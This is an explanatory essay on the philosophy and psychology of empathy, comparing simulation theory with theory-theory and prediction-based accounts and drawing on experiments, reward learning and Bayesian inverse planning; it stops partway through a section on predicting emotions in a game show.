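# Does Empathy Require Simulating Another Mind, or Only Predicting Their Responses?

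## What is being asked when we ask whether empathy needs simulation?

In its broadest sense, empathy is grasping, sharing or being moved by what someone else feels. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), which Theodor Lipps had extended from the theory of art to the problem of how we know other minds. David Hume and Adam Smith had called much the same thing "sympathy" in the eighteenth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* recounts, some psychologists later studied how accurately people read one another, while others studied why people care about one another. Both groups called their subject empathy, which has caused some confusion.

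People also disagree about how empathy works. One view is that we empathise by simulation, running another person's situation through our own mind and feelings. The other is that it is enough to predict, by any means, what the person feels and will do, and to be moved by that prediction.

### A hand in a car door

Suppose you see a friend shut her hand in a car door. You wince, you know that it hurts, you want to help her, and you expect her to cry out. Each of these reactions can occur without the others, but they are easy to mistake for a single reaction because they usually occur together.

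If the wince comes with an unpleasant feeling, and you know that the pain behind it is hers, you have *affective empathy*. De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, use the word "empathy" only for this case and set four conditions: you are in an emotional state; it resembles the other person's; seeing or imagining her state caused yours; and you know that she is the source of your state. They leave open how close the resemblance has to be. Your own fingers are not throbbing, so a strict reader could deny that your state resembles hers, while a lenient one could say it does because you both feel bad.

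Unlike empathy, *emotional contagion* involves sharing a feeling without knowing whose it is, as when panic spreads through a crowd. The usual example is a newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry, though *The Nature of Empathy* (Spaulding, Svetlova and Read) notes that some researchers attribute this to the unpleasantness of the sound.

*Cognitive empathy* is working out correctly what someone thinks or feels, with or without sharing it. You could know that your friend's hand hurts and feel nothing yourself. Predicting that she will cry out is a further step, from what she feels to what she will do.

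*Empathic concern*, which many writers call sympathy or compassion, is wanting to help her for her sake. The psychologist Dan Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, describes it as feeling *for* someone in need, whereas affective empathy is feeling *as* she feels. Batson uses the term only for the tender feeling, which produces the wish to help, but the two go together closely enough to share a name here. Concern also differs from *personal distress*, in which her accident upsets you and your first wish is to stop being upset, which you could do by looking away.

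### Simulation and prediction

Simulating another mind means using your own mental processes as a model of it. *Two Mechanisms for Simulating Other Minds* distinguishes two ways of doing this. In *mirroring*, perceiving another person's state directly triggers the same kind of state in you. When you see her fingers caught in the door, something in you reacts as if to pain, and you learn about her state from that reaction. In *self-projection*, you imagine yourself in her situation, notice what you would feel, and attribute that feeling to her. You can do this when there is nothing to mirror, for instance if she tells you about the door on the phone a week later.

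The prediction account requires less, only a model that forecasts her feelings and responses without having to re-enact anything. You might make the forecast from knowing that car doors are heavy, that fingers are sensitive and that people who trap their fingers tend to shout. The best-known version is *theory-theory*, on which we understand minds by applying general knowledge of how mental states work. That knowledge may be tacit, and it may consist of rules of thumb rather than a scientific theory. According to Spaulding and colleagues, theorising draws on a large body of information about people, while simulation needs little, because you use your own mind instead.

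The names of the two accounts can mislead a little, because someone who projects herself into the car-door scene is also making a prediction. Everyone in this dispute agrees that empathisers predict, but they disagree about whether the prediction has to come from a re-enactment.

### Reward, value and prediction error

One further idea matters for the question of caring, namely that people might come to feel for others by learning from reward. *Reward* here means an internal signal that strengthens whatever thought or action came just before it, or weakens it if the signal is negative. *Value* is the reward that a learner currently expects from a situation or an action. The *reward prediction error* is the reward received minus the reward expected. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, give the simplest rule that connects them:

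new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose you fetch ice for your friend's hand. You have never done this before and expect little from it, a value of 2 on some arbitrary scale. Her face relaxes, which is worth 10 to you, so the prediction error is 10 − 2 = 8. With a learning rate of 0.25, the value of fetching ice rises to 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4. If the same thing happens again, the error is only 6 and the value rises to 5.5. If the second attempt is instead worth 0 to you, the error is −4 and the value falls to 3. With enough repetition, a learner comes to expect roughly what she gets, so the errors shrink and the learning stops. The learning rate lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the latest outcome counts. At 0.9, outcomes before the last couple of tries hardly affect the value, while at 0.2 they keep their influence much longer.

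Neuroscientists adopted this rule partly because short bursts of activity in the midbrain's dopamine neurons behave like the error term. The reward can also be social. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge mention some studies in which the expected outcome was being liked by someone and others in which it was having helped someone. They caution that the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, responds to both social and non-social prediction errors, so activity there while a person helps is not evidence of a special warm glow from helping.

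"Prediction" here can mean forecasting another person's feelings, as in the prediction account of empathy, or forecasting your own reward, as in a reward prediction error. You could be excellent at forecasting a friend's pain even if it had no effect on your own reward.

### Does the word imply a matching feeling?

The question of whether empathy needs simulation can be about what the word means, how human beings work, what other mechanisms could do, or where caring comes from. Suppose three more people are at the car. A nurse who has treated hundreds of crushed fingers doesn't wince, but she knows exactly what has happened and goes for the ice. A baby in the back seat bursts into tears at the scream. A colleague who lost a promotion to your friend winces just as you do, and a second later feels rather pleased.

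Which of them empathises depends on the definition. In *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes identifies three. Researchers who study how we understand minds count any correct understanding of another's feeling as empathy, so the nurse empathises. She also does by the definition of people who value empathy as a force for good, who count any kindly feeling. But most neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, according to Heyes, require that the empathiser's emotion resemble the other person's and be caused by it. By that definition, the resentful colleague empathises, at least while he winces, and the nurse does not.

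Philosophers have also defined empathy in other ways. According to *What is empathy for?*, to empathize with a friend in pain you must be aware that she is in pain, aware of what such pain feels like, and on that basis aware of how she feels. You don't have to be in pain yourself at the time. The philosopher Dan Zahavi also treats empathy as a way of being aware of others' experiences, and accepts that an expert torturer may rely on it. *Into Your (S)Kin* objects that this conflicts with the common intuition that empathy involves some basic goodwill. Empirical work hasn't settled on a definition either. *Nature can suffer, too*, a study of empathy with ecosystems, limits the word to sharing experience and taking perspectives, and classes warm or tender feelings as compassion.

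No experiment could settle how to define empathy, and Batson is surely right that the label matters less than distinguishing the phenomena. Even if empathy requires a matching feeling by definition, it doesn't follow that we *understand* others by simulating them, because the understanding could come first. You might infer from the thud and the trapped fingers that she is in pain, and feel awful as a result. Heyes allows that deliberate appraisal of this sort could in principle produce a matching emotion without automatic resonance, though she thinks that it rarely works alone.

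### How do people in fact do it?

This question is empirical, and introspection is a poor guide to it. The nurse may say that she just knows, but she could be simulating without noticing, so the missing wince proves little. Your own wince doesn't prove much either, because it might be how you learned that the door hurt her, or it might be a side effect of having already worked that out.

Spaulding and colleagues report that most theorists now accept that people both theorise and simulate, and argue about when they do which. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Sharing and Understanding Others' Emotions*, Zaki and Ochsner think that the either/or debate owed a lot to how the experiments were designed. Researchers interested in shared feeling showed people silent films or pictures and asked for no judgement, while those interested in mental states gave people written stories and asked for explicit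 inferences. Each group therefore found the brain system that its task was bound to engage.

In one of their own studies, the two kinds of evidence conflicted. People watched silent videos of someone talking about an emotional event and read a sentence that supposedly summarised it, so a cheerful face might come with a sad story. Viewers who relied on the face showed more activity in brain regions also involved in one's own actions and sensations, while those who relied on the sentence showed more in regions associated with reasoning about minds. This fits the idea that people have two routes and shift between them depending on the cues available. But the finding is a correlation, so it can't show that either route is necessary. At the car door, you have her face, her scream and your knowledge of doors all at once, and you quite possibly use all three.

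### Could another mechanism do it as accurately?

Even if everyone always simulated other minds, another mechanism might work equally well, so evidence about human brains cannot by itself show that simulation is *necessary*. We also have to compare how well the mechanisms perform.

If your friend had lost all feeling in that hand years ago, your wince would lead you to ascribe to her a pain she doesn't have. The nurse, who has read her medical file, would correctly expect her to look down in mild surprise and open the door. Such errors are common, and Zaki and Ochsner list ascribing one's own states (above all one's own knowledge) to others among the standard mistakes of social judgement. The case doesn't refute simulation, because if you had known about the numbness, you could have imagined the accident without the pain. But it does show that a simulation is only as good as the information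 that goes into it, and a supporter of the prediction account will say that this information then explains much of the simulation's accuracy.

De Vignemont and Singer, by contrast, suggest that sharing someone's emotion also activates the motives and actions that go with it, which gives a quicker and more precise estimate of what she will do next than detached inference can. They concede that this works only to the extent that the two people's experiences overlap. Someone who has never had vertigo, for example, can hardly share the fear of a person frozen on a ledge, and has to rely on reasoning instead.

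A model might predict without error that a woman with crushed fingers will scream, swear and go to the hospital, yet contain nothing that corresponds to how the injury feels. The model has succeeded if empathy means predicting her responses correctly, but by the standard of *What is empathy for?* it has left out the main thing, her feeling of pain.

### Does either mechanism make anyone care?

Spaulding and colleagues observe that an intelligent psychopath may be very good at inferring other people's emotions and still feel no sympathy, so inference alone does not produce concern. Simulation explains shared feeling more directly, but it does not produce concern by itself either. Suppose your friend is in pain and is not, at that moment, feeling tenderness towards herself. Simulating her state would make you feel pain, but not tenderness towards her. Spaulding and colleagues conclude that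 a simulation theorist, too, must add something to explain sympathy.

The resentful colleague is an example. Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, suspects that people run brief, involuntary simulations of one another's feelings all the time, and that these feed hostile emotions as readily as kind ones, as when someone senses a rival's suffering and responds with glee. Sharing another person's pain can also cause personal distress, and the easiest way to relieve it may be to leave.

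Batson and the primatologist Frans de Waal disagree about whether concern requires a shared feeling. Commenting on Batson's essay, de Waal argues that empathy explains altruism because identifying with others makes their situation partly our own. Batson answers that we feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who is feeling nothing we could share. He thinks imagining oneself in the other's place can lead to concern, but unreliably, because people get absorbed in their own reactions.

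Batson and three colleagues also ran an experiment in which undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her (4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that our concern for others is concern for the self we see in them. It is weaker evidence against simulation, because concern was self-reported and a reader can imagine a puppy's broken leg. De Waal could also reply that a creature that had never resonated with anyone would not have learned to worry about the unconscious victim.

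The learning rule from the ice example leaves the same gap, because it describes how values change once a reward arrives but not what counts as a reward. If your friend's relief is rewarding to you, the rule will strengthen fetching ice, but if her pain is rewarding, as it is to the colleague, the rule will strengthen whatever keeps her hand in the door. Even a perfect simulation or prediction of her pain would not determine which of the two you find rewarding.

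## What does the simulation account say, and how well does it hold up?

Suppose your friend with the crushed fingers was about to catch the last train to her sister's wedding, and you wonder whether she will now go to the station or the hospital. On the simulation account, you work out what she will do by pretending to be in her situation and making the decision yourself. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed this account in 1986 as a rival to theory-theory, and Alvin Goldman did much to make it prominent.

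### How an off-line simulation runs

You begin by setting aside your own plans and pretending to want and believe what she does. She wants to be at the wedding, and she believes that there is no later train and that her hand is bruised rather than broken. You feed these pretend desires and beliefs into the system that makes your own decisions. It processes them as it would real ones and produces a decision to catch the train. You don't set off for the station, because you have disconnected the system from action, and you ascribe the decision to her instead. Philosophers call this process *off-line* because the system does its usual work without its usual inputs or consequences.

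The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains simulation by describing two ways to predict how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. You could apply aerodynamic theory to the plane's specifications, or you could build a model and watch how it behaves. Simulating another person is like the second method, except that you don't need to build a model, because one human mind can serve as a model of another.

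Goldman treats empathy as a simulation that ends in an emotion. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues point out that this emotion doesn't stay off-line. If you pretend to believe that your dog has died, the system that produces your emotions takes the pretence as input and produces actual sadness. They call such a simulation "input deviant", since only its input is abnormal. The account can therefore readily explain affective empathy, but it still has to explain how you recognise that the real feeling is about somebody else.

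The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a definition on which a mental state simulates another person's if it resembles that person's state and comes from reusing the mechanism that produces such states in the first place. The definition includes both conditions because neither is enough alone. Someone who knew enough about human vision could calculate what a banana looks like to you and form an accurate image of it by reasoning alone. Her image would resemble your experience, but she would have used a theory to produce it. A person who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while you look at a banana is reusing her visual system, but she isn't simulating you because her image doesn't resemble your experience.

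### Where Gordon, Heal and Goldman differ

Goldman describes three stages. You simulate your friend's state, look inward and classify what you find (as a decision or as disgust, for example), and then judge that she is in the same kind of state. Only the last stage counts as understanding her. Your wince might lead you to judge that she is in pain, but it is not itself a judgement about anyone.

Gordon's version of simulation does not rely on introspection. You imagine being your friend in her situation, rather than being yourself in it, much as an actor takes on a part, and that can already amount to representing her state of mind. If you also want to say what she believes, you ask a question about the world while still in the part. For example, to find out whether she believes there is a later train, you ask, as her, whether there is one. Gordon calls this an *ascent routine* and takes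 the idea from Gareth Evans, who observed that we settle whether we believe something by considering whether it is true.

Peter Carruthers, a critic of both versions, objects that the routine works for beliefs but is hard to extend to intentions, hopes or fears. This is a difficulty for a theory of empathy, because answering a question about trains or car doors does not obviously tell us how much her hand hurts. He also argues against Goldman that if we understood others by first inspecting ourselves, some creatures or patients should be able to introspect but not read other minds, and he finds no such cases.

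Heal thinks that logic, and not only experiment, can help show that simulation has a large role in how we understand people. But Heal limits this role to thoughts that make sense in light of one another. If you know that someone wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, you can reason as they would and conclude that they will call the restaurant. But if you know only that they have taken a certain drug, you have to be told what it does. By this standard, you can simulate your friend's reasoning about the train, but not how a slammed door causes pain, because the pain doesn't result from reasoning.

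All three now leave some room for general knowledge. Goldman's mature view is a hybrid in which simulation has the main role. Goldman counts mirroring as a simple, automatic form of simulation, citing among other things the mirror neurons that fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches the same action. The size of simulation's role is less clear, because Goldman says that we "often" simulate but declines to say how often.

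### Economy, and errors that leak from the self

The main argument for simulation is that it needs so little stored knowledge about people. The psychologist Paul Harris gives what may be the best example. If someone asks you whether other English speakers would accept a sentence as grammatical, you probably read it and notice whether it sounds right to you, rather than consulting any beliefs about English speakers. Nichols and colleagues, who are sceptical of simulation elsewhere, find this quite plausible.

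The simulation account is attractive because it is economical, but that doesn't show that people's minds work that way. Better evidence comes from the mistakes that simulation should cause. If you use your own mind as a model of someone else's, you start by attributing all your beliefs and preferences to them, and you have to suppress those that don't fit. Suppression takes effort, so some of those beliefs and preferences should remain.

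In a 1977 experiment on such leaks, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT", and then what proportion of other students would agree to do it. The students' estimates varied with their own choices. Short and Riggs (2016) report in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* that those who agreed to wear the sign thought 60 per cent of their peers would, while those who refused put the figure at 27 per cent.

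The simulation account predicts a gap in this direction, but so do other explanations. A student with nothing else to go on could reasonably treat their own choice as some evidence of what similar people would choose. A theory-theorist could also say that people generally believe others mostly think as they do. Short and Riggs reply that simulation needs no such extra belief, because every simulation starts from the other person's resemblance to oneself. That is a fair point about simplicity, but the experiment's results are consistent with both accounts.

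### Could contagion be a by-product of prediction?

An animal that simulates another's response but fails to disconnect it from its own behaviour will do what it was only trying to predict. For example, an animal that runs its own fear response to predict what a frightened neighbour will do may become frightened too. *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy* (Mafessoni and Lachmann, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which such accidents can persist under natural selection even though joining in never benefits the animal that does it.

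In the model, one animal (the actor) responds to something around it, such as an aggressive rival, while another (the observer) watches. The observer does best by responding differently, perhaps by avoiding the fight and stealing the food. Copying the actor harms the observer and benefits the actor. Three types of observer compete. The first has a fixed, inborn response to what it sees, the second learns only from watching others, and the third simulates by applying what it learned from its own experience as an actor.

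Which type wins depends on how much each can learn before the world changes. Let lifetimes end at a rate of 1, let the environment change at rate *e*, let *L* be the speed of learning, and let *p* be the share of encounters that an animal spends as an observer. In a simplified version of the model, the chance of having the right information is

fixed response: 1 / (1 + *e*)

learning from watching: *pL* / (1 + *e* + *pL*)

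own experience as an actor: (1 − *p*)*L* / (1 + *e* + (1 − *p*)*L*)

Suppose the environment changes four times in an average lifetime, *L* is 50, and an animal spends 5 per cent of its encounters watching. The fixed responder is then right 20 per cent of the time and the one that learns by watching 33 per cent, while an animal's own experience would be a correct guide 90 per cent of the time. The simulator loses some of that benefit because it can misread the situation or copy by accident, but it could lose a lot and still do better than the other two.

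The copying survives because running its own response more strongly helps an observer predict the actor but also makes it more likely to act out that response. Selection therefore favours an intermediate strength, at which the gain from better predictions outweighs the harm from occasional copying. The observer can't easily block the copying in advance because it doesn't know which response to block until it has run the simulation. It could raise its threshold for acting in general, but it would then sometimes fail to react to dangers to itself. In the cases that Mafessoni and Lachmann tried, the observer ended up copying in at most about 2 per cent of interactions. Full suppression could evolve only if simulating a response and performing it were very sharply separated, which they think unlikely in a noisy nervous system.

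They added relatives to the model only afterwards. When the two animals are kin, a benefit to the actor indirectly benefits the observer, which can make copying more or less common, depending on the payoffs. They suggest that simulation evolved for predicting others, including rivals, and that selection later favored using it to help kin.

Mafessoni and Lachmann's argument is about what could have happened, and it assumes that stronger re-enactment yields better predictions, which they call a challenge for future research. Simulators lose to individuals using other mechanisms when the environment is stable or there is plenty to learn from watching, and they do less well when individuals differ from one another. The account explains how contagion could evolve, but not affective empathy, and it expressly leaves out sympathy.

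The model also leaves out a competitor, an animal that remembers how it behaved in the past and reasons from that without re-running anything. It would have the simulator's information and might escape the contagion. Nichols and colleagues describe a human version. To feel with a man whose dog has died, you could pretend that your own dog has died, or you could remember when it did, and the memory would make you sad without any pretence. They use this point against one of Goldman's favourite pieces of evidence for simulation, an experiment in which the psychologist Ezra Stotland had people watch someone undergo a painful heat treatment. Those who imagined the heat on their own hands showed more distress than those who watched the person's movements closely or imagined how that person felt. But the instruction to imagine the heat may have led people to remember burning themselves.

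### The price of a lottery ticket

If you predict people by running your own decision system, your predictions should reflect its quirks, even ones you have never heard of. Critics of simulation looked for a quirk that people have but fail to predict, and found one in a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer. A few days before the Super Bowl, Langer sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool to workers in an insurance office, letting some choose their ticket and assigning tickets to the others. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had been assigned a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67.

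Two of the critics described the study to a group of students, who predicted no significant difference. Harris and Goldman replied that the students had the wrong inputs. Each of Langer's subjects had known only one condition and had kept their ticket for days, while the students heard about both conditions and predicted the result a minute or two later. Nichols and colleagues accepted this and designed a fairer test.

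Nichols and colleagues first repeated the study without the delay. Thirty people received a ticket for a $30 lottery as thanks for completing a grammar task, and half of them chose theirs from three. About five minutes later, those who had chosen asked $6.29 on average to sell their ticket back, while the rest asked $1.60. New observers then watched a video of an actor posing as a participant in one of the two versions, and predicted the price. The 38 who saw a choice predicted $7.82 on average, and the 39 who saw no choice predicted $9.37. Because a few predictions were extremely high, the researchers also calculated the averages without any above $15, which were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The observers remembered whether the person had had a choice, and they came from the same population as the people whose prices they were predicting, so the researchers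 saw no way for a simulation theorist to explain the observers' failure to predict the effect of choosing.

Their result is suggestive but weaker than that. Without the extreme answers, the observers predicted a gap of $1.15, which is in the right direction but smaller than the real gap of $4.69. The predicted gap wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show there was none. The effect itself is also in doubt. The original repetition had only 15 people in each group, and when Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues tried to reproduce Langer's effect in the mid-1990s, they mostly failed. If choosing a ticket doesn't reliably raise its price, observers who predict no difference have made no mistake. The same observers predicted the person's grammatical judgements correctly 84 per cent of the time, as Harris would expect.

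Even if the effect is real, it doesn't refute Heal's version, because valuing a ticket more for having picked it is hardly rational. Stich and Nichols, in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, accept that Heal's theory is distinctive and needs a separate answer. Other simulation theorists can say that watching a choice doesn't create the attachment that making one does. This reply defends the account, but it implies that simulation fails when being in a situation changes a person in ways that picturing it does not, as may well happen with severe pain and grief.

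### Errors that lean one way

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) makes a more general argument from error. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide, many people draw a curved path. Someone using a scale model might also get the landing point wrong, but their mistakes would scatter evenly around the right answer. Mistakes in the same direction suggest that people are applying a false theory of motion, and Saxe thinks many of our mistakes about minds are like this.

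In one experiment, four-year-olds sat beside an adult in front of two dishes, a round one with red and green beads and a square one with only yellow beads. The experimenter moved a bead from the round dish into a bag, keeping it hidden from view, and only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, the children overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult didn't know, while one whose own knowledge affected the simulation would say green. The answer "red" makes sense if the children were applying a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

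Adults also make one-sided errors. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often each was responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and what they expected their spouse to say. People claimed about equal responsibility for both kinds of event, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected even more bias. People can also expect others to behave better than they do. Short and Riggs recall that when Stanley Milgram described his obedience experiment to 14 Yale students, they predicted that between 0 and 3 per cent of people would give the strongest electric shock. In fact, 26 of the 40 participants did.

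Simulation theorists could question the premise about models. A scale model of a slide that is slightly too slippery will also err in one direction, so a one-sided error does not by itself reveal a theory. Short and Riggs reply along these lines. Milgram's participants were sweating while a man kept telling them to continue, whereas the students were sitting calmly with a description. The students' own tendency to obey was therefore not active, so it never entered the simulation. Short and Riggs call this a *bias mismatch*, and it explains why the error always goes the same way. They think a mismatch of emotion also accounts for over-cynical predictions. It would have to work differently there, because the spouses predicted a bias that was absent, and leaving something out of a simulation can't by itself add one.

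The bead result is harder to explain away. "Red" was neither what the child believed nor what an ignorant adult would believe, so wrong inputs don't explain the answer unless we can also say why they were wrong in this particular way. Short and Riggs attribute the answer to young children's limited processing capacity. Saxe allows that a mixed account, in which people use their beliefs about minds to set up a simulation, could explain all these errors, but points out that it loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

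The argument from error weakens the simulation account of empathy only to a limited extent, because it concerns beliefs, inferences and decisions, and Saxe grants that something like simulation is plausible for some basic emotions, especially disgust and fear. A person could be wrong about what a frightened man will conclude and still feel his fear by simulating it.

### Is a simulator just using a tacit theory?

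Daniel Dennett raised a different worry, that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If you pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what you will do when the wind blows, your answer will depend on what you know about bridges. Dennett asked why pretending to be another person should be any different.

Goldman answers by distinguishing two kinds of simulation. In a *theory-driven* simulation, you work out each step from what you know about the target, as you must when simulating a bridge, or as a computer does when it predicts the spread of a forest fire from equations about wind and moisture. In a *process-driven* simulation, you start a process in yourself that is like the one in the target and let it run. You don't need to know how the process works, provided that you and the target really are alike. Frank Jackson objected that you must still assume that other people resemble you,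 which is already a small theory. But the simulation works because the resemblance exists, whether or not you have any view about it.

A harder version of the problem comes from the idea of tacit knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a system tacitly knows a theory if its causal workings match the theory's logical structure. Your decision system presumably matches some theory of human decisions in this way, so by running it you would be using a theory you tacitly know, and the two accounts would no longer be distinct.

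Nichols and colleagues propose a way to tell theory from simulation. Knowledge or ignorance of the relevant facts should affect a prediction that comes from stored information about minds, but not one that comes from off-line simulation. So if people start predicting the higher price after you tell them about Langer's lottery tickets, it looks like they are using a theory. The test works well for people who only simulate, but less well for people who combine simulation with theory, because they could use the new fact to adjust the inputs and then run the simulation as before. Most real cases are probably mixed. You may predict your friend's decision about the train through a process you know nothing about, but you had to know that she was fond of her sister before you could start it.

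### Must an empathiser replicate the feeling?

Even a perfect simulation might not count as empathy. Shaun Gallagher, who writes in the phenomenological tradition (the branch of philosophy that studies experience as people live it), says that someone who projects the result of a simulation onto another person understands "only myself in that other's situation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simulation theorist's reply that people perceive and reason in much the same way, and that where they differ, we do often make this mistake. This is a good reply if the question is how people actually read minds, but a weaker one if empathy means succeeding in understanding the other person, because it implies that simulation works worst on the people least like us.

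Dan Zahavi argues that empathy is closer to perception than to re-enactment. You see your friend's pain in her face and in the way she clutches her hand, without first feeling a pain of your own and attributing it to her. Feeling the same pain would be a separate response, and it could even distract you from her. Matthew Ratcliffe, who often draws his examples from psychiatric illness, adds that empathy frequently begins with recognising that another person's experience is unlike any you have had. A therapist may be empathising very well when she listens to a severely depressed patient, asks questions and gradually appreciates how different the patient's world is. If she instead assumed that depression was like her own bad weeks and imagined one of those, she would feel something but misunderstand the patient.

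Pierre Jacob accepts that simulation is a poor definition of some kinds of understanding, but he thinks the appeal to direct perception fails. If your friend's pain is just her grimacing and clutching, the appeal amounts to behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states are nothing over and above behaviour. If her pain is something more, seeing the behaviour isn't enough, and you also need assumptions about the context. A woman crying at an airport may be heartbroken or overjoyed, and it helps to know whether the plane has just landed or is about to leave. Jacob's criticism doesn't settle whether you use this context by imagining yourself at the gate or by knowing what usually happens at airports. It also gives no reason to think you must feel what she feels, so Zahavi could concede that empathy requires more than seeing her face and still deny that it requires copying her feeling.

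## How could someone predict another's feelings without simulating them?

Someone who had never felt pain could still learn that people who trap their fingers in car doors tend to cry out. She might predict other people's feelings from cues, from general knowledge about people, or by calculating how likely each feeling is given what a person does. None of these methods obviously requires her to re-enact anything, but they differ a lot in how well they work in new situations.

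### From cues to a theory of minds

A toddler who has often seen a grimace followed by a cry will learn to expect a cry when she sees a grimace. The learning rule from the ice example can produce this expectation if we replace the reward with 1 when a cry follows and 0 when it doesn't. If people cry after 80 per cent of the grimaces she sees, her expectation will settle at around 0.8. She doesn't need any idea of pain to learn this. But a grimace can be misleading, because weightlifters grimace too, and you can't see one when a friend tells you on the phone that she has broken two fingers.

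Theory-theorists think we manage such cases because we know, in general, how mental states work. Gordon's *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* describes the core of this supposed knowledge as the claim that beliefs and desires together cause intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the grocery store. If you know this, you can explain why he has left the house, predict where he is going and arrange to meet him there. If the store has closed early and Steve doesn't know, you can also predict that he will walk to a locked door, even if you have never seen anyone do that.

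The same approach extends to feelings. You know that crushing a finger injures it, that injuries usually hurt, and that people in pain want it to stop. You also know some exceptions, such as anaesthetics. From this you can predict that a friend who crushes her finger will pull her hand free and look for ice, and that she won't if the finger is already numb from an anaesthetic.

Children seem to have some of this knowledge early. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children attribute beliefs and desires by the age of five, assuming that people plan their actions to gain as much as possible with the least effort. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes experiments that found a simpler ability in infants. Babies of six to twelve months watched shapes move around a screen, and if they had information about any two of the surroundings, the movement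 and the goal, they could infer the third. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, who ran these experiments, think that infants expect efficient movement before they have any idea of a mind. A simulation theorist could reply that the babies were using their own ability to plan, although they would have been applying it to shapes that were not much like them.

### How silence can be evidence of distress

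General knowledge rarely settles what someone feels, so a good predictor also has to deal with uncertainty. Suppose your friend says that her hand is fine and then goes silent for the rest of the drive. Before the silence, you thought there was a 20 per cent chance that she was distressed. You also think that she would go silent with probability 0.7 if she were distressed and 0.2 if she were not. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

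P(distressed | silent) = P(silent | distressed) × P(distressed) / P(silent)

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability that she is silent but not distressed is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the overall probability of silence is 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30. The probability that she is distressed, given her silence, is therefore 0.14 / 0.30, or about 0.47. Your estimate has more than doubled, but she is still slightly more likely to be fine than distressed.

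You can use the result to predict what she will do next. If her probability of crying within the hour is 0.5 when she is distressed and 0.02 otherwise, the chance that she will cry is now 0.47 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.02, or about 24 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent before she went silent. The rule also allows for differences between people. If your friend is so quiet that she would be silent with probability 0.6 even when nothing was wrong, your estimate rises only from 0.20 to about 0.23, because her silence is weak evidence of distress.

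Bayes' rule doesn't specify how you get the 0.7. You might have counted how often distressed people went silent in the past, or worked it out from what you know about pain and pride. You might also have imagined being distressed in that passenger seat and noticed that you didn't feel like talking. In that case, you used simulation to get a number for a calculation that looks purely statistical.

### Working backwards from a plan

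Counting past cases doesn't help when the situation is new. Baker and colleagues instead get the probabilities from a model of planning, which calculates how likely a fairly rational agent with a given goal would be to take each action. Bayes' rule then reverses the calculation to infer the goal from the action. They call this *inverse planning* and compare it to vision, which reverses computer graphics by recovering a scene from an image.

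In the model, each step towards a goal takes effort, and the agent usually but not always takes the route that requires the least. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power *βV*, where *V* is the action's expected value (the effort with a minus sign) and *β* measures how reliably the agent chooses the best option. Suppose your friend gets out of the car and walks to the station by a road that passes a pharmacy and takes two more units of effort than the direct road. If she only wants the train and *β* is 1, she would choose the longer road with a probability of about 0.12. Suppose that probability would be 0.9 if she also wanted painkillers. If you initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that she wanted them, seeing her take the longer road should raise that to about 76 per cent. You can work this out without having seen an injured person choose between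 those two roads.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on people watching a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through simple mazes. In the first experiment, whenever the animation paused, 16 people rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to goal B. If the dot went around the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. Predictions from the best planning model, which allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97.

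This is weaker support for inverse planning than it seems, because a simple cue did almost as well. A rule that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, since it gave the same answers as the planning model on most trials. Another experiment separated the two more clearly. Twenty-three people watched the dot travel to its goal, sometimes with a detour through the same spot on every journey, and then judged which way it would go from a new starting point. After repeated detours, people expected another. A planning model that allowed for intermediate goals correlated with their judgements at 0.96, while an extended version of the simple rule correlated at only 0.54. It seems that a cue is often enough to tell where someone is heading now, but that people use something more like a model of goals to predict what the same agent will do elsewhere.

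This result warrants caution because the participants already knew that the dot was an agent with a goal, and no single planning model was best in every experiment. The mazes also leave out feelings.

### Predicting envy on a game show

To predict someone's feelings, an observer has to work out how they will react to what happened, given what they wanted and expected. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of how people do this, using the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players promise each other to share a pot of money, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

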